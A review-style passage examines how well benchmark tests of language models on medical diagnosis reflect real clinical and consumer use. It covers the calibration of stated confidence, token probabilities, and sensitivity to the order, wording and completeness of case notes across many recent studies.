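Open weights let a researcher rerun a test on the same model, though this doesn't make the model any more like the one a patient uses. By contrast, a company can change its product at any time. OpenAI, for example, announced "improved clinical answers" in its product for hospitals on 16 November 2026, so a test from October describes an earlier version. Even a model's name may not identify exactly what was tested. Freyer and colleagues reached their models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts, and had to fix the host and turn off automatic switching.

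### Same prompt

Patients' use appears closest to zero-shot prompting, because patients rarely include solved cases when they ask a model what might be causing their symptoms.

The patient's question is only part of the text a chatbot receives. Developers usually put a system prompt before it, containing instructions that the user doesn't see. Many products also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a document collection and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The model may also have tools, such as a calculator or access to other programs. The researcher's plain prompt matches what the patient types but includes none of these additions.

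These additions are growing. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduces agents that can operate other healthcare software and plugins that connect to it. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that the agents use GPT-6 Astra and Luna, and that the release includes an upgraded clinical search and more than 20 plugins. A test of a current model through its programming interface can leave all this out too, so using the right model is not enough to reproduce the product. Freyer and colleagues, for instance, deliberately excluded retrieval, browsing and tools. They also counted one model at two reasoning-effort settings as two configurations, since the setting controls how much the model works through a problem before answering.

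Hospitals that run open models also add other components to them. In Lv and colleagues' survey, the PLA General Hospital in Beijing was building a local knowledge base for DeepSeek to use. A maternity and children's hospital in Guangdong planned a knowledge base, one large model for patients' questions and several small agents for triage. Zhang and Beheshti give no evidence for their claim that clinics won't write solved examples. They may still be right, but some clinics evidently do much more work than writing examples would take. The survey used hospitals' own announcements from early 2025, which may have overstated how advanced the plans were. One of the affiliations listed on the survey is a company that develops such systems.

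When Hager and colleagues removed the system and user instructions, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy fell by 16.0 points on pancreatitis but rose by 5.1 points on cholecystitis. This suggests that a vendor's instructions could either remove a failure or introduce one, so we can't assume that a plain prompt always makes a model look worse than the finished product.

The tests also differ from ordinary use in asking for a diagnosis with a confidence score. A patient is more likely to ask "should I be worried?" and get several paragraphs without a number. Findings about self-reported confidence apply directly only to products that ask the model for a score. With other products, the reader has to judge the model's confidence from the tone of the reply, which these tests don't measure.

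### Same input

The text about the patient is often the least realistic part of a test. Tahermazandarani and colleagues used four-option examination questions, which are unlike what people type into a clinical system, and they acknowledge that the results may not carry over to real decisions. In the mental health review, only 13 of the 41 studies checked a model against clinicians' assessments with real patient data. The others used substitutes such as vignettes, examination questions and social media posts. Of the 27 DeepSeek studies that Jiang and colleagues reviewed, 22 used simulated cases, and the median study had only 21 cases.

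Real records are closer to what a hospital system would receive, but a researcher has usually selected them and put them in order. Hager and colleagues tested models with and without this help. In one version, the models got all the information needed for a diagnosis at once. In the other, they started with the history of the illness and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans themselves. Average accuracy was lower in the second version, falling from 58.8% to 45.5% for Llama 2 Chat, from 67.8% to 54.9% for OASST, and from 65.1% to 53.9% for WizardLM (the last two are also built on Llama 2). A single-prompt test may therefore overstate how well a model would do when nobody has gathered the facts for it, but it is a better match for a second opinion on a finished set of notes.

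Patients often provide much less information than clinical notes contain. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (2026), Benton interviews Jordan Dale, the hospital's chief health AI officer, about why answers are poor when patients leave out context. A written vignette normally contains every relevant fact, so it can't fully reproduce this problem.

A consumer chatbot can also have more information than the test provides. In 2026, OpenAI began letting US users connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*). If the young man with abdominal pain had connected his records, ChatGPT might have found out that a surgeon had removed his appendix, even if he forgot to mention it. But it would have had to pick that fact out of years of unrelated results. A 100-word note doesn't test how much the extra information helps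 or whether the model can find the relevant fact in it.

### Same user

In most of these tests, a computer program sends the model one message and accepts the reply. A doctor can reject a diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient, or ask the model what else it considered. A test without this review measures the model's errors, not the errors that would get past a doctor, and it can't show how much the review improves care.

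Patients usually have no such check. In the American Medical Association survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them about it. Another 29% said no patient had mentioned it. In this respect, a test without human review matches home use better than hospital use, but a single-prompt test still leaves out follow-up questions.

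### Where the stand-in fits

| Deployment | Model | Prompt | Input | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open model on a clinic's own computer, with a plain prompt | Good match if the test uses the same model and compression | Good match | Good match if the test uses real notes | A doctor reads the answer |
| DeepSeek inside a Chinese hospital | Similar to the larger models in some tests | Partial match, since some hospitals add knowledge bases or agents | Partial match, since records may be longer and less tidy | Usually a doctor |
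| Assistant from a vendor or record company | Often unknown | Poor match, because the vendor may add instructions, search and tools | Partial match | Usually a doctor |
| Consumer chatbot | Poor match, since the popular ones are closed and newer | No solved examples, but hidden additions | The patient's own words, sometimes with connected records | A patient, usually alone |

An untuned open model works best as a stand-in for the first row. If a clinic downloads Llama 3 8B, compresses it to four bits and pastes in notes with a request for a diagnosis, testing the same set-up on similar notes gives direct evidence of what the doctor will see. No survey has counted such clinics. This use may be more common among small practices and enthusiasts than among the hospitals that answer surveys, but that is a guess.

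For hospitals that use DeepSeek, testing a 32- or 70-billion-parameter model is a reasonable first approximation, but testing a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 is a weak one. A failure in a small open model is mainly a reason to look for the same failure in vendors' assistants and consumer chatbots, and gives no usable estimate of how often it happens in them.

Invented cases can quickly be rerun on a commercial chatbot. A researcher who has written 50 pairs of vignettes to test Llama 3 can give the same pairs to ChatGPT, with its search and hidden instructions in place, and keep the open model as a fixed point of comparison. Researchers can't do this with MIMIC records, because PhysioNet's rules bar them from entering the records into any service that stores or reviews what users type. The most realistic notes therefore can't be used to test the chatbots that patients use most.

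## Does the stated confidence warn of a wrong diagnosis?

A confidence score can only warn a doctor of a mistake if it tends to be lower when the diagnosis is wrong. On exam questions, many models state nearly the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. Some studies that vary the evidence in a case have found that confidence changes with the evidence, but these results are based on few errors or on averages over many cases.

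### Right and wrong answers get similar scores

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 655 questions from licensing examinations in five specialties and two GPT-4 rewordings of each, 1,965 versions in all. Each model had to divide 100% confidence among the four answer options. Averaged over the models, confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones.

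The six most accurate models did slightly better, with stated confidence of 72.5% for right answers and 69.4% for wrong ones. For the six least accurate, the figures were 79.6% and 79.5%. Omar and colleagues report GPT-4o's 5.4-point difference as the largest of any model, but their table shows 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B. Qwen2-7B, a small model, stated higher confidence in its wrong answers (76.4%) than in its right ones (74.5%).

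A difference of 5.4 points isn't much use to a doctor. If GPT-4o's scores roughly follow a bell curve with the spread the paper reports, its AUROC would be about 0.60, not far above the 0.50 of random guessing.

A model's average confidence can match its accuracy without showing which answers are wrong. Qwen2-72B was right 57.8% of the time, and its confidence averaged 57.7%. But its confidence averaged 58.6% when it was right and 56.5% when it was wrong, so a doctor would have little idea which answers to recheck.

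Omar and colleagues also report that less accurate models tended to be more confident (a correlation of −0.40, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). There were large exceptions, such as GPT-4, which was more accurate than Qwen2-72B, at 66%, but had an average confidence of 84.1%.

### How far confidence exceeds accuracy

Boie and colleagues tested six newer models, all closed, on 2,000 questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 were between 0.091 and 0.094, and GPT-4o was worst at 0.127. Gemini had the second-highest accuracy, at 90.4%, but ranked fifth on calibration because it was overconfident.

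Calibration varied even more between specialties than between models. Average ECE was 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident, and 0.041 for skin. Boie and colleagues suggest that skin diseases may be more common in training data, or that questions on preventive medicine have less clear-cut answers. They didn't control for the difficulty or style of the questions, so they couldn't test either idea. If some official answers are debatable, the answer key may account for some of the apparent overconfidence.

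Tahermazandarani and colleagues used 500 questions from the same collection and included two small open models. The table's last column is calculated from their results.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Wrong answers given with high confidence (at least 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 17 of 86 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 90 of 108 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 124 of 147 |
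| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 111 of 125 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 249 of 251 |

Mistral's confidence is useless as a warning at the 80% cut-off, because all but two of its wrong answers passed it. GPT-5 looks far better, with four out of five wrong answers below 80%. But its average confidence was only 81%, so many of its right answers must have been near or below the cut-off too. A doctor who rechecked every GPT-5 answer under 80% would catch most of the mistakes, but might also have to recheck a large share of the correct answers. Tahermazandarani and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure how well GPT-5's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

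The two studies used different samples of questions and different prompts, but their results agree fairly well on the models they share. In both, GPT-4o had an ECE of roughly 0.12 and GPT-5 was much better calibrated. GPT-4o's overconfidence is therefore unlikely to come from the wording of one prompt.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the questions. In the strongest, they told the model that the information might be insufficient and that it should answer cautiously if uncertain. Average confidence fell by 4.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and by less than 2 points for the other models. They interpret this as a failure to recognise uncertainty. However, the warning removed no information from the questions, and accuracy hardly changed, so a well-calibrated model would have had little reason to lower its confidence. GPT-4o-mini's confident error rate did fall, from 24.8%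 to 16.2%.

### When the right answer is missing

Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the right option in some questions with "insufficient information". The results for these questions are harder to interpret because two measures of caution favor different models. GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" less often than GPT-4o (19.2% versus 38.2% of questions), but it also made fewer confident errors (18.6% versus 42.8%).

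Both can be true because doubt can show up in the option a model chooses or in its confidence score. Of the 500 questions, GPT-5 declined 96 and got 404 wrong, 93 of them (about 23%) with high confidence. GPT-4o declined 191 and got 309 wrong, 214 of them (about 69%) with high confidence. Compared with the unaltered questions, average confidence was 12 points lower for GPT-5 and 5 points lower for GPT-4o.

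Which model is safer depends on what the doctor sees. If the software displays only the answer, GPT-4o is safer because it declines twice as often. If the software hides any answer with a confidence below 80%, GPT-5 is safer. The result also depends on the cut-off. GPT-5's average confidence was still 69%, so a cut-off of 60% would let through many more of its errors.

GPT-5's behaviour may be reasonable, since a model that could produce the missing answer might well pick the closest remaining one and give it a low score.

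The open models did badly on both measures. Mistral declined 23.8% of the questions and gave nearly all its wrong answers with high confidence. Llama 3 declined 15.6%. Its listed rate of confident errors is higher than its listed rate of wrong answers, so it is safest to conclude only that it rarely declined and was usually very confident.

### When accuracy rises and confidence doesn't

Another way to test stated confidence is to change how well a model performs and check whether its confidence changes too. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, this way on 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV. The model read each patient's measurements and diagnosis codes as text and predicted whether the patient would have an acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

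Some of the four prompts included four solved examples, and some listed the five facts about the patient that had most influenced XGBoost, a conventional prediction program the researchers had trained on similar records.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 49.0% | 85.6% |
| No examples, with XGBoost's five facts | 52.0% | 85.6% |
| Four examples | 68.3% | 93.7% |
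| Four examples, with XGBoost's five facts | 75.3% | 93.9% |

Confidence seems to have depended on whether the prompt contained examples, rather than on accuracy. Confidence and accuracy moved together between the first and last rows, but between the two rows with examples, XGBoost's facts raised accuracy by 7 points and confidence by only 0.2.

Qwen's stated confidence also failed to distinguish between patients. With four examples, the AUROC of the confidence scores was 0.533, close to chance. Dasula and colleagues sorted the patients into three groups by XGBoost's confidence. Qwen's accuracy varied from 54.3% to 73.8% across the groups, but its average confidence was always between 93% and 95%.

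The paper concludes that stated confidence carries "zero information" about correctness on this kind of data. That is too general a conclusion to draw from one small model and one task. Without examples, Qwen never correctly identified a patient with kidney injury, so it probably answered "no" almost every time. Those results are weak evidence about whether confidence indicates correctness when a model is actually doing the task. The results with examples are more informative, but predicting kidney injury from a list of measurements is quite different from naming a disease from a doctor's note.

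### Evidence that confidence responds to the case

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, reached a more favourable conclusion. He borrowed a method from psychophysics, in which researchers change a stimulus in controlled steps and measure how people's judgements change. His stimulus was the evidence in 45 invented vignettes. In each, the model had to decide whether an older patient's memory problems were due to Alzheimer-type disease or depression.

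The evidence ranged from strongly favouring Alzheimer's to strongly favouring depression, with undecidable cases in the middle. At each level, some vignettes were clear, some included conflicting signs, and some left out important information such as test results or a relative's account. Nazzal gave every vignette to gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, with three versions of the prompt. Of the 135 responses, 108 were to vignettes that had a right answer.

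The model got 93.5% of those right with an average confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.876, far higher than that of the models in the examination studies. Confidence averaged 85% when the evidence was strong and clear, but 64% when the case was undecidable and information was missing. All 27 replies to undecidable cases included a request for more information, as they should have.

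The AUROC is much less certain than it looks because the model made only seven errors. All seven came from two of the conditions, and since each vignette appeared three times, they involved at most five different vignettes. A few more high-confidence errors could have lowered the AUROC considerably.

Five of the errors occurred when moderately strong signs of Alzheimer's disease conflicted with signs of depression. Accuracy in this condition was 44.4%, but confidence averaged 72.8%. Confidence was still somewhat higher for the four right answers, averaging 76%, than for the five wrong ones, averaging 70%. Across all the vignettes, missing information lowered confidence by about 5 points, while conflicting information had no measurable effect. This is a serious problem for clinical use because a patient with early dementia may also be sad, tired and sleeping badly.

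Much of the high AUROC probably comes from the mix of cases. Most were easy, and the model gave the easiest ones its highest scores, so separating them from a few hard ones was not very difficult. A warning that a case is hard is still useful, but the AUROC would probably be lower on a test of hard cases.

Nazzal ran the same test on four other models as an exploratory comparison. GPT-5 had the highest AUROC, 0.919, but this estimate is based on only about six errors. GPT-5-nano had an AUROC of 0.644, a more precise estimate because it made about 31 errors. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC was undefined. Its average confidence was 78.6%, so it was underconfident on these cases.

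*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) instead varied how much of each case the models received, from 1% to 100%. It used 583 cases from three datasets, turned into doctor–patient dialogues or short reports. As GPT-4.1 received more information, its accuracy and stated confidence rose together, with a correlation of at least 0.98 on every dataset. Llama 3.1's correlations were 0.87 to 0.97.

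These correlations are strong, but each one compares only six pairs of averages, one pair for each amount of information. A model that stated higher confidence for longer cases could score just as well even if it could not distinguish its wrong diagnoses from its right ones. The result does suggest that the prompt alone doesn't determine confidence, at least in these models.

### Confidence during a simulated consultation

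*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) tested whether models revise their confidence sensibly as test results come in, using 934 cases from published case reports. Six models took a simulated oral examination, in which they questioned and examined a patient, gave a provisional diagnosis, ordered tests and then gave a final diagnosis. At each stage they could list up to five diagnoses, each with a confidence from 0 to 1.

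Average confidence rose from 0.45 to 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.38 to 0.78 for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Chiu and colleagues describe both as well calibrated, based on a plot of confidence against a mixture of strict and lenient accuracy scores. The choice of score makes a large difference. Gemini's top final diagnosis was right in 35% of cases under the strict rule and in 75% under the lenient one, which also accepted broader disease categories and reasonable alternatives. A confidence of 0.77 fits the lenient figure but would be extreme overconfidence under the strict one. (The comparison is rough, because 0.77 is an average over all the diagnoses Gemini listed, not just the top one.)

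Chiu and colleagues report that all the models tended to become more confident in diagnoses they kept after seeing the test results, whether or not those diagnoses were right. Their table supports this for five models, whose confidence rose by 0.05 to 0.12 on average, but the average change for Grok 3 Mini was zero. A doctor might reasonably take a rise in confidence after testing to mean that the tests supported the diagnosis, but with these models that would often be a mistake.

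Chiu and colleagues describe a 63-year-old man with a drooping face, numbness that moved from side to side, and very high blood pressure. Before any tests, the model's leading diagnosis was a stroke in the brainstem, with a confidence of 0.7, which was essentially correct. It then ordered a CT scan, which detects only about 41% of strokes in that part of the brain. The scan showed no new stroke, and the model changed its leading diagnosis to a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary blockage that causes no lasting damage. Its confidence in this wrong diagnosis was also 0.7. The case was chosen to illustrate a type of failure, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens.

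### Naming one diagnosis or several

A model can also express uncertainty without a number, by listing more than one possible diagnosis. Song, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *MENTALBENCH*, tested this with 24,750 invented psychiatric cases covering 23 disorders. They generated the cases with psychiatrists' help from the rules in DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis.

The relevant cases involve pairs of disorders with overlapping symptoms, such as major depression and bipolar II disorder. In 6,525 ambiguous cases, both disorders remained plausible, and the model had to name both. Another 13,050 cases included a detail that ruled one out. The prompt allowed one or more answers in both types, and only the exact set of diagnoses counted as correct.

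| Model | Ambiguous cases (two answers) | Unambiguous cases (one answer) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.5% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.5% | 9.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 55.4% | 2.5% |

The closed models at the top of the table usually diagnosed one disorder, even when the case supported two, while the open models at the bottom often failed to rule out a disorder when they should have. Each tendency produces a good score on one type of case and a bad score on the other. A single diagnosis from GPT-5.1 therefore doesn't mean that the alternatives have been ruled out.

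The models did much better on the unambiguous cases when prompted to choose only one answer. Song and colleagues conclude that the models often have the necessary knowledge but can't work out how many diagnoses a case supports. But the instruction also makes the task easier, because a model can no longer lose the mark by adding a second disorder. The closed models' results on ambiguous cases are more relevant to safety, since a patient's notes don't state how many diagnoses are correct.

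### Self-reported confidence or token probability?

If a model's stated confidence is unreliable, the probabilities it assigns to its own words might be a better warning. Tahermazandarani and colleagues compared the two on the questions with the right option removed. Mistral's average stated confidence was 99.8%, but the average token probability of the letter it chose was 65.7%. For Llama 3, the figures were 97.0% and 28.0%.

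They conclude that self-reported confidence systematically overestimates the internal probability. Their results support this only for the two open models. GPT-4o stated 86.3% and had a token probability of 88.3%, and GPT-4o-mini stated 87.1% and had 91.3%, so in these models the stated confidence was slightly lower. (OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for GPT-5.)

Llama 3's 28.0% is also suspiciously low. The most probable of four letters must have a probability of at least 25%, so an average of 28.0% means that the model gave all four letters nearly equal probability on almost every question. Removing the right answer could make a model less certain, but this is an extreme effect for one that got 75% of the original questions right. The program may have read the probabilities at the wrong point in the reply. Even if the figure is correct, a lower average only reduces overconfidence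 and doesn't show that token probability is any better at identifying wrong answers.

Ren and colleagues tested 27 ways to measure confidence in free-text diagnoses. Self-report was better than token probability at separating right from wrong diagnoses on two datasets of doctor–patient dialogues, one synthetic and one more realistic, but worse on licensing questions with the answer options removed. Some measures performed very differently across datasets. One, based on how widely Llama 3.1 spread its probability over possible next tokens, had an AUROC of 0.766 on the licensing questions but only 0.501 on the synthetic dialogues.

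Long medical names help explain why token probabilities can mislead. In one case, a model wrongly diagnosed anticholinergic toxicity, a type of drug poisoning. The name takes five tokens: "Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity". The model gave the first token a low probability, but after "Ant" the rest of the name was almost certain to follow. The average over the five tokens was therefore 0.754, which suggests fairly high confidence. The average can be that high even if the first token's probability is close to zero. Multiplying the probabilities would have produced a low score, but this method tends to give longer names lower scores.

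Studies outside medicine disagree too. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than token-based probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues found that agreement between repeated answers worked better than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) offers a partial explanation: the best-performing method can change with how researchers measure confidence, even when the answers are identical. In the medical results, token probability seems most promising when the answer is a single letter. For free-text diagnoses, there is no good reason to assume that it is better than asking the model how confident it is.

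### Why are models overconfident?

Researchers have suggested several causes but tested few of them. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate the way people express confidence. People rarely write "I am 35% sure it's appendicitis", so a model that learns from their text may learn to sound sure. This would also fit models' tendency to give round numbers near the top of the scale. None of the medical studies here tested this idea. Testing it would require training similar models on texts that differ in how they express confidence.

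Tahermazandarani and colleagues blame training that rewards answers. Most training questions have an answer, and developers teach models to be helpful, so a model may learn to pick something even when it should decline. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't compare models before and after such training. It also accounts for a reluctance to decline better than it accounts for high confidence scores. GPT-5 declined less often than GPT-4o but gave lower confidence scores, so a model can be more reluctant to decline without stating higher confidence.

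The evidence for the effect of format is better because researchers have changed the prompt and measured the result. In Dasula and colleagues' study, adding examples raised confidence by 8 points, though it also raised accuracy. In Nazzal's, replacing lettered options with the names of the two conditions lowered confidence by about 3 points on the same vignettes. Format can therefore raise or lower a model's stated confidence overall, but it doesn't explain why wrong answers get nearly the same confidence scores as right ones.

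Boie and colleagues suggest that each company's training leads its models to use the 0-to-100 scale differently. If so, some of the differences in ECE arise because some models tend to give higher numbers than others. The researchers say they didn't test this, but comparing the models' AUROCs would be one way to check.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Within the GPT-5 family, Boie and colleagues found the full model better calibrated than the mini and nano versions, though the three may also differ in training. Omar and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. They cite Qwen2-72B and Qwen2-7B, which both had a difference of about 2 points. But the larger model was more confident when right and the smaller one when wrong, so this pair weakly suggests that size helps.

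## How do the diagnoses change when the case or the wording changes?

Some changes to a patient's notes should change the diagnosis, and others shouldn't. If the young man with abdominal pain turns out to have had his appendix removed, appendicitis should no longer be on the list. If his blood results move from below the physical examination to above it, the diagnosis should stay the same. Language models have failed tests of both kinds of change. The failures fall into five groups: sensitivity to order and wording, early commitment to a diagnosis, a default answer that barely depends on the case, too little urgency, and dependence on language.

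### Four abdominal diseases, 2,400 patients

Much of this work follows Hager and colleagues (2024), who used the records of 2,400 patients with acute abdominal pain from MIMIC-IV. Each patient had appendicitis, cholecystitis, pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the large bowel). The models, all built on Llama 2, had to name the disease in their own words. Those models are long out of date, but later researchers have reused the patient records and the tests.

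On a subset of 80 patients, four hospital doctors worked from the same complete information as the models. The German doctors, who were still in training, averaged 87.5% accuracy, and a more senior American doctor reached 92.5%. The models' averages were 16 to 25 points below the doctors'. Most models matched the doctors on appendicitis and fell furthest behind on cholecystitis and diverticulitis. Meditron, one of the medical models, labeled most cases of cholecystitis "gallstones" without mentioning the inflammation. When the general models had to request the findings themselves, their accuracy on the full set of patients fell by a further 11 to 13 points.

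Giving the model more information didn't always improve its diagnoses. Llama 2 Chat did 18.5 points better on cholecystitis when it was given only the patient's history and the scan reports than when it was also given the examination and blood tests. On pancreatitis, it did 21.6 points better with only the history and the laboratory results. A doctor can't exploit this, because choosing the most useful test for a patient requires already having a good idea of the disease.

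The models probably struggled partly because they couldn't reliably interpret test results. Hager and colleagues gave them single results with the normal range alongside and asked whether each was low, normal or high. Llama 2 Chat classified only 26.5% of the low results and 50.1% of the high ones correctly, while guessing would get about a third right. Deleting all the normal results from the cases generally improved the diagnoses.

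The researchers also put the physical examination, laboratory results and scans in every possible order, always after the history. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis differed by 18.0 percentage points between the best and worst orders. The largest differences for the other two models were 7.9 and 5.4 points, both on cholecystitis. The best order varied by disease, so a hospital couldn't fix the problem by choosing one order for all its notes.

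Small changes to the request also affected accuracy. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" raised accuracy by at most 7.0 points (Llama 2 Chat on diverticulitis) and lowered it by at most 10.6 points (WizardLM on cholecystitis). The two phrases can mean different things for a patient with several illnesses, but Hager and colleagues had included only patients whose first-listed diagnosis was one of the four diseases, so the correct answer was the same either way.

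### What later work on these patients found

Scores from later uses of this dataset aren't always comparable. *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of tests on clinical text, lists the four diseases in the prompt, and the model must pick one. "Gallstones", Meditron's mistaken answer, isn't on that list, so the mistake would disappear even if the model hadn't improved. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the same 2,400 cases to test teams of models.

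The most recent results, in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), come from the same hospital database, though not necessarily the same patients. The paper covers 546 emergency admissions with Hager's four diseases and eight others. One of the systems tested was an agent, a program in which a language model requests examinations and tests before diagnosing. Running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the agent got 98.6% of appendicitis cases right, 94.2% of pancreatitis, 90.7% of diverticulitis and 81.2% of cholecystitis. In 2024, the best of Hager's models got 82.0% on appendicitis, the easiest of the four, when it had to gather the findings itself. Four physicians who worked up a related sample of 290 patients, with seven of the twelve diseases, got 77.6% right. The large gap between models and doctors found in 2024 therefore doesn't apply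 to current systems on these diseases. But the same agent got only 37.1% of pneumonia cases right, so its success on the four abdominal diseases doesn't extend to every disease.

Bao and colleagues also built Decision2Care, a system in which a model gives a probability to each option on a list and fixed rules choose the next step. They reworded its questions, shuffled its answer options and changed the format of the record. Across the 14 variants, average accuracy changed by −2.1 to +1.3 points. The system was much steadier than Llama 2 Chat, but the order tests differed, because Hager's experiment shuffled the patient's findings instead of the answer options. A stable average can also hide changes in individual patients' diagnoses if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

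Accuracy on pancreatitis fell by 54 points when Bao and colleagues removed the results for lipase and amylase. It should fall, because an inflamed pancreas leaks both enzymes into the blood. Removing the routine blood tests made no difference. Cholecystitis was still a weakness. Of Decision2Care's 144 wrong answers on it, 103 were diagnoses of gallstones without inflammation, the same mistake that Meditron had made two years earlier.

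### Order and wording

Hindsight affects the wording of nearly every test built from hospital records, because researchers usually take the patient's story from the discharge summary, whose author already knew the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much this helps the models. They wrote up 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV in several ways and had four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

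| What the model read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% |
| Record from the emergency department's front desk, plus earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| Summary that a language model wrote from the hospital record, as many tests use | 39.7% |
| History section of the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version left the differences as large as before. Often a symptom gives the diagnosis away. "Melena" (black stools), for example, strongly suggests bleeding in the gut. A patient may have reported it on arrival, or a doctor who already knew about the bleeding may have picked it out of a long conversation. MIMIC contains no notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time, so there is no way to tell which happened from the records. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the difference of 14 to 20 points as an upper limit on the effect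 of hindsight.

Hager and colleagues also took their histories from discharge summaries and masked the disease names, so their scores are probably somewhat too high. The doctors they tested read the same text, so this problem affects the gap between doctors and models less than it affects the scores themselves.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a second wording of the prompt with one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Its accuracy fell from 45.1% to 26.2% when it was given the discharge histories, but only from 24.5% to 22.1% when it was given just the patient's sex and main complaint. The full history therefore added about 21 points with the first prompt but only about 4 with the second. A researcher who had used only the second prompt might have concluded that this model can hardly use a patient's history.

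Evidence on the order of facts has also grown, but some of it needs careful reading. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a model diagnosed 100 cases from up to six facts, presented one after another. Reversing the order of the same facts lowered the score from 70.3 to 44.3. However, the score is the average accuracy over the six stages:

$$\text{score}=\frac16\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathbb{1}\{\text{diagnosis after fact } k \text{ is right}\}$$

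Part of the 26-point drop comes from how the score is calculated. If a scan that settles the diagnosis comes first, the model can be right at all six stages and score 1. If the scan comes last, the model may be right only at the sixth stage and score 1/6, even though its final diagnosis is the same. The drop therefore doesn't show how many final diagnoses changed.

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) reports a test that swapped two blocks of sentences in notes on children with suspected appendicitis but kept every fact. When used alone, the language models tested were generally weak and variable on the rearranged notes, and several lost more accuracy than a hybrid system that combines a language model with a conventional prediction program.

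### Early commitment

Hager and colleagues found signs that their models settled on the first plausible diagnosis without requesting tests that could refute it. Guidelines for all four diseases recommend a physical examination, preferably first, but WizardLM asked for the results in only 63.9% of cases. Among the patients with pancreatitis, OASST requested pancreatic enzymes for only 56.5% and diagnosed 44.1% correctly.

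Stopping early can also explain part of the effect of order. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) rearranged the evidence in simulated consultations that a model could end whenever it was ready to diagnose. This changed 29.0% to 52.9% of the final outcomes, depending on the model. The study then compared only consultations that had continued until the model had received the same evidence in both orders. In these, 6.2% to 20.6% of outcomes differed, excluding Qwen3-8B, which usually stopped too soon to be included. So order still mattered when the evidence was the same, but probably much less than when a model could stop before receiving all of it.

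An important finding can prompt a model to answer too hastily. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) presents a case over several messages and places the key laboratory result early, in the middle or late. In examples with GPT-5-mini, an early result could trigger an immediate diagnosis, while a late one delayed the answer and sometimes allowed a correction. When the question came late, holding back the key information until the later messages helped prevent an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%.

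The broadest study of this kind is *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, by Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026). They tested 21 off-the-shelf models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 vignettes from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work. Each vignette moves in steps from the differential diagnosis to tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. At each step, the model had to select every correct option. They ran each vignette three times, with web search and optional reasoning settings turned off, and medical students marked the answers.

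Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information. However, the failure rate on differential diagnosis was often above 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", whereas doctors keep several possibilities open.

The 80% figure owes a lot to the marking. An answer counted as a failure if it left out one correct option or included one wrong one. Suppose there are eight options, and a model judges each correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all eight right in only

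$$0.8^8\approx 0.17$$

of cases, a failure rate of 83%. The study's accuracy scores, which seem to give partial credit, show a smaller gap. In its statistical analysis, accuracy on differential diagnosis was about 21 points lower than on final diagnosis. That is still a substantial weakness, and it appeared in nearly every model.

It is less certain that the weakness is premature commitment. A model fails a select-all question whether it lists too many diseases or too few, and the failure rate doesn't distinguish between these errors. In Song and colleagues' psychiatric cases, the closed models tended to name too few disorders and the open ones too many. Rao and colleagues could test their explanation by counting the missing and extra options in the answers they already have.

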